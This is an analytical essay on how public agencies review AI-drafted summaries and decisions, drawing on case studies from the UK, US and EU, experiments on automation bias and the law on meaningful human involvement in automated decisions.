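Asylum claimants can correct the record of their interview, but they cannot see or correct the summary. The Home Office does not tell them that a model has written one. In another answer on Parallel Parliament, Norris said that the department does not give claimants details of its processes or tools, and that introducing AI had not changed this. A claimant who finds a mistake in a refusal letter can challenge the refusal but cannot tell whether the mistake began in the summary. Electronic Immigration Network quotes a legal opinion, commissioned by Open Rights Group, that warns the tools may "filter out" crucial information.

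Outsiders have little more information about the tools. Open Rights Group says the department has refused to release the instructions it gives the model, and neither tool appears in the government's public register of algorithms. In June 2026 Britain's information regulator, the ICO, allowed the Home Office to withhold information about its evaluation of the pilots (*Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). Two ministerial answers of 28 April also conflict, with one describing the summarisation tool as operational and the other, on Parallel Parliament, saying it was not.

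Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports that the Home Office has promised to publish updated evaluations. It also says the borders inspectorate has asked Open Rights Group for information as it chooses next year's inspections.

### Summaries of safeguarding referrals

The Disclosure and Barring Service decides who may not work with children or vulnerable adults in the UK. Employers must refer certain staff to it, and caseworkers at the first stage, called triage, decide what to do with each referral. A language model now summarises the evidence in referrals that arrive through the online portal, and the software attaches the summary when a caseworker first opens the case. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) describes the tool from an official record the agency published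 in October 2026.

This tool improves on the Home Office pilot in one important respect, because it cites the source document for each point in the summary. The agency also requires caseworkers to review the source material, and they seem to have time for it. About 16 people handle roughly 1,200 cases a month. That is three or four a day each, which leaves about two hours per case if they do nothing else.

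The agency lists over-reliance on the summaries as a risk. Its remedies are training, guidance, mandatory review of the sources, management oversight and quality checks. Illingworth objects that these mostly amount to telling people to rely on the tool less. That is a little harsh, since a quality check can catch a mistake whatever the caseworker was told. However, the agency has not published the results of its checks.

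Citations help a caseworker find false statements more than they help her find omissions. Automated checks test whether the summary follows from the passages the software retrieved but, as Illingworth points out, not whether it retrieved the right ones. A summary could leave out a page describing an earlier complaint and still pass every check, with all its citations correct.

Errors that count against a person are more likely to be discovered than errors in their favour. If the agency proposes to bar someone, it sends that person the information it is relying on and allows eight weeks for a reply, so a false accusation in a summary has a good chance of coming to light. But if an omission leads a caseworker to close a case at triage, the person referred has no reason to complain, and the agency, like a child-abuse hotline, may learn of the mistake only if someone makes another referral.

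The agency tested the tool on invented data, then on 15 redacted training cases, then on about 140 real ones. It has published no accuracy figure. Even if the testers had found no serious omissions in the 140 cases, the true rate of such omissions could be as high as about 2%, or up to 25 cases a month.

### Nevada's drafted appeal rulings

In Nevada, people who are refused unemployment benefits can appeal to an official called a referee, who holds a hearing and issues a written ruling. In 2024 the state signed a contract with Google for a system that would analyse the hearing transcript and evidence and draft the ruling for the referee to review. Todd Feathers described the plan that September in a Gizmodo article, *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*.

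State officials wanted to clear appeals faster, and expected the model to produce in minutes a text that could take a referee hours to write. They promised that no ruling would go out without human review, and planned a committee to monitor the system for invented facts and bias.

A legal-aid lawyer in Nevada replied that the state would save that much time only if the review was cursory. If a referee needs three hours to write a ruling and two hours to check a draft properly against the record, the draft saves one hour. A manager who expects it to save nearly three will press the referee to check less. The saving could be larger if checking is much quicker than writing, which Nevada could find out by timing both.

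Mistakes in these drafts could be hard to correct. If a claimant takes the case to court, the judge generally cannot replace the referee's findings of fact, so an invented fact that the referee approved might survive that stage of appeal. It is unclear whether Nevada's referees now use the system.

### Claims at the Department of Veterans Affairs

Officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs say AI will not replace the people who process veterans' benefit claims. Representative Nikki Budzinski, an Illinois Democrat, said some employees had reported incorrect information from the department's claims-processing technologies (Robles, 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). Her Democratic colleagues were also worried about staffing levels.

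The employees who reported these errors had noticed them, as human reviewers are meant to, but their reports don't show how many errors other staff missed. The risk from an error also depends on whether the technology summarises medical records, leaving the processor to make the decision, or proposes a decision that could take effect with a single approval. The staffing dispute matters in either case, because fewer people handling the same number of claims would have less time to check each one.

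### The missing edit and rejection rates

None of these four agencies appears to have published how often staff edit, reject or reverse what a model has written. This gap is easiest to fill for drafts, because an agency could save each one and compare it with the text the official signed. It could count changes to wording, findings of fact and outcomes separately. If a referee rewords 60 of 100 drafts but changes the outcome in only two, either number alone would give a misleading picture of the review.

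For summaries, the closest equivalent would be the share of errors that did not carry over into the decision. The Home Office could make a first estimate from the 45 faulty summaries its experts identified, by checking whether the decisions in those cases repeated the faults. If 40 of the 45 decisions relied on the correct facts, the caseworkers were a strong safeguard. If only ten did, a rule that they must read everything gave claimants little protection.

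Appeals are a slower source of evidence. According to Tuckett's report, the Home Office could no longer give decision-making offices data on asylum appeal outcomes after it changed its case-management system, though it expected to fix this by the end of 2025. Without this data, an office cannot tell whether tribunals have overturned more refusals since the summaries were introduced. Even with the data, it would need to know which caseworkers had used the summaries, and how, to link any change to them.

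## How reviewing a drafted decision differs from reviewing a risk score

Agencies publish little about how their officials edit AI drafts. Most of the evidence therefore comes from hospitals, where doctors have edited AI-drafted replies to patients since at least 2023, and from experiments with caseworkers, law students and doctors. None of these studies gave the same people risk scores for some cases and drafts for others, so any comparison between the two is indirect.

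### A judgment that arrives with its reasons

Suppose an official is deciding a disability benefit claim. If she has only a risk score of 14 out of 20, she still has to read the medical reports, apply the rules and explain the result, so she must form a judgment before she can close the case. A drafted refusal already contains the relevant facts, the rule and the reasons, so she can close the case by signing it, without forming a judgment of her own.

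Reviewers who are shown a ready-made answer may accept it over what they already know. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles on 45 multiple-choice questions about food-benefit rules. Thirty-one worked unaided, and the others saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The researchers chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong. The table gives the share of correct answers on the 35 questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion.

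| Question | No suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 30% | 85% |
| Medium | 54% | 22% | 79% |
| Hard | 22% | 13% | 68% |

Wrong suggestions did the most damage on the easy questions, which most caseworkers would have answered correctly on their own, though only four questions were easy. Caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its true accuracy (0.04), and they agreed with less accurate chatbots about as often as with more accurate ones. Still, the group with the least accurate chatbots, which were right 53% to 73% of the time, did better overall than the unaided group.

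The subject matter is close to entitlement decisions, but these caseworkers advise applicants and do not decide claims. The researchers also asked them not to look anything up, so the experiment is most informative about officials who review a draft without opening the file or the rulebook.

A bare number can mislead people as badly as a drafted decision. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists saw an AI's suggested category for each mammogram, and 12 of the 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a much smaller effect among pathologists who received numerical advice, with about 7% of their assessments changing from right to wrong. The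 *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools and varies with the task, the interface and accountability. There is no good evidence that drafts are generally more persuasive than scores.

Drafts influence what people send. According to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, doctors in one study sent significantly longer replies when they had AI drafts. They kept the drafts' pleasantries but made substantive changes. In an example from *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, a doctor left the first paragraph alone and personalised the second. This is harmless in a friendly message, but if the first paragraph of a drafted benefit decision describes the claim as being about back pain, an official who edits only the rest may never consider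 the claimant's depression.

### Omissions, inventions and misapplied rules

An official reviewing a risk score has one number to check, and the original records may show that it is wrong, as they did during the software fault in Allegheny County. A drafted decision can contain many different errors, such as describing a phone call that never happened, applying last year's income limit or leaving out a letter from the claimant's doctor.

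Williams (2026) argues in *From Process to Evidence* that a reviewer can check an invented statement against the record, but can find an omission only by redoing the work the tool was supposed to save. A misapplied rule is between the two in difficulty, because the reviewer can look up the rule but may also need a fact that the draft left out.

Omissions are common in medical summaries. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten doctors commented on 147 AI summaries of patients' records. *OmitEHR* (2026) reports that the doctors flagged 46 omissions and 5 inventions. The true number of omissions may be higher, since doctors could flag only those they noticed. The gap was smaller in a separate set of emergency-department summaries by GPT-4, an older model, where 47% contained omissions and 42% contained inventions.

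Many omissions do no harm. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found six omissions and one invention in 50 drafts. When six doctors wrote the notes for the six affected cases by hand, they left out the same item 58% of the time. The invention was more serious, because the draft recorded treatment that nobody had given. Five of the six doctors removed it, but the least experienced one did not. One invention is not enough to estimate how often reviewers miss them.

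In benefits and child welfare, deciding which facts matter is often the hard part of a case. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a Canadian child-welfare agency, found that language models could not identify which case notes were relevant to a family's goals, especially in complex cases. Newer models may do better, but a caseworker's knowledge of what is relevant will still be hard to replace if she has never written it down, as in the Danish job centre.

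Software can catch some omissions. The OmitEHR system picks out the sentences in a patient's record that are most likely to matter and uses a language model to check whether the summary covers them. This takes under 20 seconds. *One note in three* (2026) reports that another automatic checker flagged 36.9% of the test notes that had an omission and 6.2% of those that had none. A reviewer can use a checker like that to decide which files to open first, but it would miss most incomplete drafts.

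### Whether checking uses up the time saved

In hospitals, AI-drafted replies to patients have saved little time overall. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reviewed 35 studies of these drafts and found inconsistent time savings and a nearly universal need for edits. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians who used the drafts wrote faster but spent longer reading before they acted, which cancelled the gain. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals used only 19.4% of the drafts. The software also drafted replies to messages that nobody answered, which gave staff more to read. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary details in drafts can create more editing for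 doctors.

In Gosciak and colleagues' study, caseworkers took about as long per question with a suggestion (37 seconds) as without one (38 seconds). That comparison leaves out the time a caseworker would need to ask a real chatbot the question.

Replying to a patient is a poor model for deciding a benefit claim. A reply is short and the doctor may know the patient, so writing one without a draft takes little time. A benefit decision may take an hour to write, so a draft could save more time, but the official also has much more to check and usually knows the claimant only from the file.

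### From overrides to edits

The study closest to entitlement work is *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026), a trial at Colorado's labour department. Eight officials who decide unemployment claims worked on 200 past cases, with AI in some weeks and without it in others. The model drafted follow-up questions for the claimant or employer, which the officials could edit, delete or add to.

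The officials used 22% of the drafts unchanged, edited 77%, and discarded 1% almost entirely. The override rate was 1% if only discarded drafts count as overrides, or 78% if any edit counts. Neither rate measures whether the edits improved the drafts.

The department's quality-assurance staff compared sets of questions without knowing who or what had written them. They strongly preferred the drafts officials had edited to the model's unedited ones, so the officials were really reviewing the drafts and improving them. But the staff did not clearly prefer the questions officials produced with AI to those they produced without it, and the AI saved an average of only four seconds per case. Officials also asked slightly more questions with AI, 4.3 on average compared with 3.8.

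The adjudicators and claims were real, but the drafted questions did not decide the claims. The officials chose topics for the questions before the model wrote them, so they had thought about the case before seeing a draft. They had no backlog to clear, and they used a small model that is now old. An official who receives a finished refusal in a busy week has less reason to think about the case before reading the draft.

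Measures of how much text people change can also mislead, because correcting one word can matter more than rewriting a paragraph. In the hospital study of draft replies, clinicians who used more than a tenth of a draft kept about 86% of its text. The doctors who reviewed chart summaries found one that called a patient's heart-valve disease "severe" when it was "moderate". Correcting that word would hardly change a similarity score, while rewriting a greeting could change it a lot.

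### The case for drafts

A drafted decision can show its evidence, which a risk score usually can't. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested this with default judgment requests from companies that buy unpaid debts. When a debtor does not respond to a lawsuit, the company asks the court to rule in its favour by default, and court staff check that the request meets the legal requirements. The researchers built a tool that recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each requirement and quotes the relevant passages from the file.

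Sixty-six law students each reviewed 12 cases, some with the tool and some without it. With the tool, they were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. They caught 17 of 18 errors that should have reduced the amount awarded, compared with 11 of 18 without it. They also caught 9 of 11 defects that should have blocked the judgment altogether, compared with 8 of 11 without the tool, but that difference could be due to chance. Students followed some of the tool's wrong recommendations but caught most of them.

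The tool saved the most time, about a third, on facts that students had to search many pages to find, such as the date of the last payment. It saved only 7% when the evidence was in one predictable place. Drafts are therefore most likely to save time where confirming an answer is much quicker than finding it.

Requirement-by-requirement review also makes some omissions visible, because a missing document leaves a requirement marked as unsatisfied on the screen. This partly answers Williams's objection, but only for facts that the listed requirements cover. Many entitlement rules, such as income or residence tests, resemble these requirements. It is much harder to use a quotation to settle whether someone is well enough to work or whether an asylum claimant is telling the truth.

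The court's existing human review was also poor. In a sample of 92 requests, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects serious enough to block a judgment, and the court had rejected none of the six. Court staff have about four minutes per case, while the students had up to ten minutes and a checklist. The tool might therefore help staff more than it helped the students, or staff might have less time to notice its mistakes.

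Citations can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered questions about skin disease, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and reconsidered. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, although the AI alone was right about 87.5% of the time, calculated from the reported figures. In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. In 25 of these, doctors thought no source supported the AI, and they kept the right answer in 23. In the other 23, they thought at least one source did, and they kept the right answer in only 8.

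The researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so doctors who already found the AI convincing may have judged its sources more generously. Unlike an official who starts from a draft, the doctors also committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. Citations are still useful, but an official needs to check whether the cited passage supports the conclusion and whether another passage contradicts it.

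Some studies suggest that reviewers can remove most of a draft's errors. *For the record*, a review of software that writes medical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Doctors checking such notes normally know what was said, but an official may have only the file. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) found no significant increase in final errors when researchers planted mistakes in draft reports, but it had about 30 reports per group, so it could have missed a large increase.

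Drafting tools could also free officials to spend longer on hard cases. In *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025), 76% of the AI's checks on application forms needed no human intervention. But checking fields on a form is simpler than deciding a disputed claim. An agency might also use the time saved to cut staff instead.

In the largest trial so far, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (*Courts of Tomorrow*, 2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges to an AI assistant with training on how to use it, the assistant with generic training, or no AI. According to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*, judges asked the AI to evaluate a decision or draft reasoning in only about a fifth of requests. Training made them more likely to decide the case themselves and use AI only to write up their reasons. Deciding first keeps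 the judgment with the official and gives her a view of her own to compare with the draft, but it doesn't guarantee that she will check the draft carefully. Lawfare reports that two American federal judges acknowledged that their staff had used AI to draft orders containing invented material.

### What happens to 1,000 drafts

An invented example shows how much opening the file matters. An agency produces 1,000 drafts, 80 of which contain a material error. Reviewers open the file in 30% of cases, regardless of which drafts are wrong. They catch 80% of the errors when they open the file and 10% when they read only the draft. A review takes 20 minutes with the file and 3 minutes without it.

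| | Open 30% of files | Open every file |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in opened files | 24 | 80 |
| Caught with the file | 19.2 | 64 |
| Caught without the file | 5.6 | 0 |
| Errors issued | about 55 | 16 |
| Staff time | 135 hours | about 333 hours |

Opening every file takes 198 more hours and prevents about 39 wrong decisions, or roughly five hours for each one. That is worthwhile if the error would cost someone months of income. Full checking still saves a third of the 500 hours the agency would spend writing the decisions from scratch at 30 minutes each, but it saves no time if writing one takes 20 minutes.

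The catch rates are assumptions. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on American food benefits, also assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the errors they examine, but nobody has measured the correction rate for AI-drafted entitlement decisions. The 16 errors that remain after full checking represent mistakes that officials miss even when they read the file.

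Choosing files better would reduce errors without taking more of reviewers' time. Suppose an automatic checker worked as well as the one in *One note in three*, flagging 36.9% of the faulty drafts and 6.2% of the sound ones. It would flag about 87 files. If reviewers opened those and a random selection of others, up to the same total of 300, they would issue about 43 faulty decisions instead of 55.

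Reviewers who open 30% of the files correct about 25 of the 1,000 drafts. As with risk scores, the number of corrections alone is not enough to work out how many errors they miss.

### How an agency could audit its reviewers

The most direct test is to plant errors in the normal queue, count how many the reviewers correct, and withdraw the ones they miss. In the example, reviewers would catch about 31% of the planted errors. With 100 planted drafts, that estimate would be accurate to within about nine percentage points. The agency could then divide the 25 real corrections by 0.31 to estimate that the original drafts contained about 80 errors.

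That calculation works only if planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones and the reviewers' corrections are right. The agency should base the planted errors on real ones and include omissions, inventions and misapplied rules, because a reviewer may catch one kind and miss another. Staff should know that the agency plants errors, but not which drafts contain them. Too many planted errors would make them unusually alert and waste their time.

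An agency can measure the quality of real outcomes with blind second decisions, in which another official decides a random sample of cases from the original files without seeing the draft or the first decision. Officials sometimes disagree even without drafts, so the agency also needs to compare pairs who both work unaided. If unaided pairs disagree in 12% of cases, and an aided and an unaided official disagree in 20%, the drafts are probably changing outcomes. Specialists can then examine the disputed cases to see whether the changes are improvements.

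Magesh and colleagues' trial offers a model, because it assigned each claim to four officials, two with AI and two without. A sample of 400 decisions would be enough to measure an error rate of 5.5% to within about two percentage points, but at 20 minutes each it would take 133 hours, nearly as long as the original review of all 1,000 drafts. Both officials may also misunderstand the law in the same way.

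Reversal rates on appeal cost less to collect, because tribunals already produce the decisions, but they cover only people who appeal. Suppose 40 of the 55 wrong decisions harmed the claimant and one in ten of those claimants appealed. The tribunal would see four of those errors and none of the 15 overpayments. A fluent refusal letter might also discourage appeals even if the decision is no more likely to be correct. The fairest comparison would be to provide drafts in randomly chosen cases, then track how many people appeal and how many succeed with and without drafts.

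Edit logs cover every case. Auditors can't tell from the logs who was right, but if the logs also record which files officials open, auditors can use them to decide what to investigate, such as an official approving 50 long drafts in a row without opening a document. A target for the number of edits would be a mistake, because staff could meet it by making trivial wording changes.

Public confidence cannot replace these checks. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people about legal decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human reviewing an algorithm's recommendation. Overall, participants considered the reviewed decisions as fair as purely human ones, even when the human had barely scrutinised the recommendation.

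## What the law counts as real human review

Planted errors and blind second decisions show whether reviewers improve decisions, but the main test in European and British data protection law is whether a person was genuinely involved in the decision at all. The result determines whether someone refused a benefit has special rights against automated decisions.

### Article 22 and the token gesture

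Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. Public agencies will usually have to rely on such a law.

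Under 2018 guidance from European regulators, an agency can't avoid Article 22 by having someone press a button, although the word "solely", taken literally, would allow it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) quotes the guidance's requirement that oversight be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Under the guidance, the reviewer needs the competence and authority to change the decision, and has to weigh the tool's output alongside all other available information.

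If the human review is genuine, Article 22 does not apply at all, and the agency also avoids extra duties to explain the logic of its tool. Agencies therefore have a strong reason to describe their reviewers as a real check, whether or not they are.

### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the underlying data. It told her in broad terms how it calculated scores, but withheld the details as trade secrets and said its customers made the actual decisions.

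In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score to the applicant, and the bank could not explain it because it would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, points out that the result depended on the German court's finding that a low score led lenders to refuse applicants "in almost all cases".

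A caseworker who nearly always follows a score is in much the same position as the bank. The judgment fits her case best if a company or another agency supplies the score. If her own agency calculates it, the concern about missing explanations is weaker, because the agency can explain both the score and the decision. A court could still reach the same result if it found that her review was only a token gesture.

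The judgment sets no percentage, and the overall override rate would be the wrong figure to use because the finding about SCHUFA concerned people with bad scores. Suppose a tool recommends refusing 100 of 1,000 claims and paying the other 900. A caseworker refuses 97 of the 100, and also refuses 100 of the 900 because documents are missing. Her overall override rate is 10.3%, which looks like active review, but she refused 97% of the claims that the tool recommended refusing.

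Even 97% does not prove that she relied on the tool. She might have read every file and refused the same people without it, just as the Dane County judge often agreed with recommendations without having seen them. The Court accepted the German court's finding of reliance and did not explain how to tell reliance from independent agreement.

The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) explains what Article 22 means for public bodies in its *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). In its view, an agency needs no specific law to use software to choose whom to check, if an official then meaningfully assesses whether the person should face consequences. An ordinary check does not normally affect someone enough for Article 22 to apply, but automatically storing the risk result or sharing it for other uses can easily do so.

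The authority also expects the official to know how the selection works and be able to judge whether it was right in the particular case. This is hard to reconcile with Rotterdam's practice, which is not to tell investigators how the city chose someone, to guard against automation bias. An agency could meet both aims by having the investigator record a finding first and then look at the reason for the selection, before the agency takes any action affecting the person.

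### Uber's two reviewers

In March 2021 a court in Amsterdam accepted a unanimous decision by two Uber employees as human intervention, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud after software detected suspicious activity. The two employees, members of a risk team, made the final decision. Under Uber's internal rules, they had to consider facts beyond the software's output.

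The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It found that Uber had not shown the reviews to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", in the translation by Fountain Court (2023), a London barristers' chambers with a member who had advised the drivers' lawyer. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court had no examples or figures for cases that the team had decided on the basis of a conversation with the driver after a first warning. The court ruled for only three of the four drivers. Uber had interviewed the fourth before closing the account, and BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that this made real human involvement plausible enough.

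Two reviewers and a written protocol were therefore not enough without evidence of what the reviewers did. Looking for an interview makes sense because the reviewer can learn facts that the software lacks, but an interview does not show that the reviewer could act on them. Australian aged-care assessors, for example, may spend three hours with a person and still have no power to change the funding level.

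In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824.99 million for automatically deactivating drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings. A notice from the French regulator CNIL, *Automated decisions* (2026), describes a "complete absence of human intervention", so the fine does little to clarify when a reviewer's involvement is too slight to count. Uber said that its policies include human reviews and that it would appeal, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

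### Article 14 and automation bias

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the tool as well as the decision. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override that output. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output, which Article 14 calls "automation bias".

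These duties have not yet taken effect. They were due to start for benefits tools and other listed uses on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. They now start on 2 December 2027 (*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS). Article 14 already has some influence, because the Dutch authority drew on it in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation paper on how to apply Article 22.

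Awareness does little to prevent automation bias, since tools misled people in Skitka's and the Joint Research Centre's experiments despite warnings. An agency could train its staff thoroughly about automation bias and still give them only three minutes per file. Article 14's broader requirement of effective oversight could do more if regulators interpret it to include time and access to the file.

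### The British test

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

The ICO, Britain's information regulator, interprets what the law counts as real human review in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should look at each decision while it can still be changed, have the authority and discretion to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked cases have had no human involvement. Organisations should also record how the human took part.

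The ICO applied this approach to recruitment in *Meaningful human involvement*. Most of the employers it dealt with thought their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that the tools were making them. In one case study, software labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager reads the green applications properly but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. In the ICO's view, the decisions about the red candidates are solely automated, even though the manager entered every decision.

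Judging each decision separately fits the evidence that reviewers' attention varies from case to case. In the earlier example, an agency produces 1,000 AI drafts and its reviewers open only 300 of the files. On the ICO's approach, the other 700 decisions could well count as solely automated, since the reviewers never looked at the underlying evidence. A claimant could not tell which group she was in, and the agency might not be able to tell from its records either, if they contain only a ticked box confirming that someone reviewed the case.

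Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards.

| If nobody was meaningfully involved | EU | UK since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Allowed with safeguards |
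| Health and other sensitive data | Further restrictions | Allowed only under specific conditions |
| Human review afterwards, on request | Required where the decision rests on a contract or consent, and among the safeguards an authorising law must provide | Required |

Disability claims usually involve health data, so the stricter British conditions would often apply to them. For other claims, an agency may prefer to admit that a decision is automated and offer a review afterwards. That could be more honest than having someone approve drafts unread, but the review would protect only people who ask for it.

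In the British guidance, still a consultation draft in mid-2026, the ICO treats a person who acts solely on the system's conclusion as a rubber stamp. The American privacy organisation EPIC argues that the guidance leaves a "massive loophole" in such cases. The wording of the guidance leaves a smaller loophole than that, but EPIC's criticism has some merit in practice, because the employers in the ICO's study had misclassified their own decisions and the candidates could not see how.

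### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, who also co-wrote the experiments on lay people predicting defendants' risk, thinks better definitions will not solve the problem. He examined 41 laws, proposals and policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that all three approaches assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that they mostly cannot.

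Green examines each of the usual elements of meaningful review. Officials often have the power to override a tool, but studies suggest they tend to use that power badly. Explanations of a tool's output can increase trust in wrong answers. Training and instructions to verify a tool's output reduce automation bias but don't eliminate it. Green attributes these failures to agencies adopting a tool because it predicts better than their staff, then asking the same staff to catch its mistakes.

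Some guidance also treats very frequent agreement with the tool as a sign that a decision is really automated. Green objects that an agency should improve or stop using a tool it trusts so little that staff must keep overriding it. Such guidance could also count against careful reviewers of an accurate tool, because they seldom have reason to override it.

Green's second objection is that a promise of human review leads people to accept flawed tools. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score at sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score that can never change a sentence is useless, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

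The promise also shifts blame to frontline workers. After police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial-recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed poor investigative work, although the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they had not chosen to buy the system.

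Before an agency used an algorithm, Green would require it to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and to give evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the tool improves people's decisions. The agency would then publish this justification, and the tool would need approval through a public, democratic process. In the Uber case, by contrast, the company did not have to prove that its reviews were real until after the drivers had lost their accounts.

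### How far the critique holds

Green's claim about human ability is too broad. Allegheny County's screeners compensated for many scores that a software fault had made too low, a finding Green acknowledges but gives less weight than other studies. The Dane County judge did better than the tool alone, and Colorado's unemployment officials improved questions that a model had drafted. Some of the overrides Green counts as harmful may also have been justified. Virginia's judges departed from risk scores partly to spare young defendants, which is a legitimate aim of sentencing.

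Other field evidence supports him, including the results for most of the mid-Atlantic bail judges and the Swedish caseworkers. An agency should therefore not assume either that its reviewers will catch errors or that they cannot. It has more reason to test them, because whether reviewers catch errors varies so much from one office to another.

The stronger reply is that removing the human removes a safeguard, even if an unreliable one. In Australian aged care, for instance, an assessor who sees that the algorithm has missed the effects of an illness can no longer raise the person's funding. This is an objection to anyone who uses Green's findings to justify full automation, but not to Green, who says that governments should not simply abandon human oversight.

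His proposal has a practical problem, since an agency cannot show how its staff will review a tool they have never used. Amsterdam partly solved this by running Smart Check on past applications before its pilot. That trial mainly tested the model, but a similar one could include planted errors to test the reviewers too.

Public approval is the weaker half of the plan. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues found that people may consider even cursory review fair, so the public might approve rubber-stamping in a vote or consultation unless the agency first had to publish how many errors its reviewers caught.
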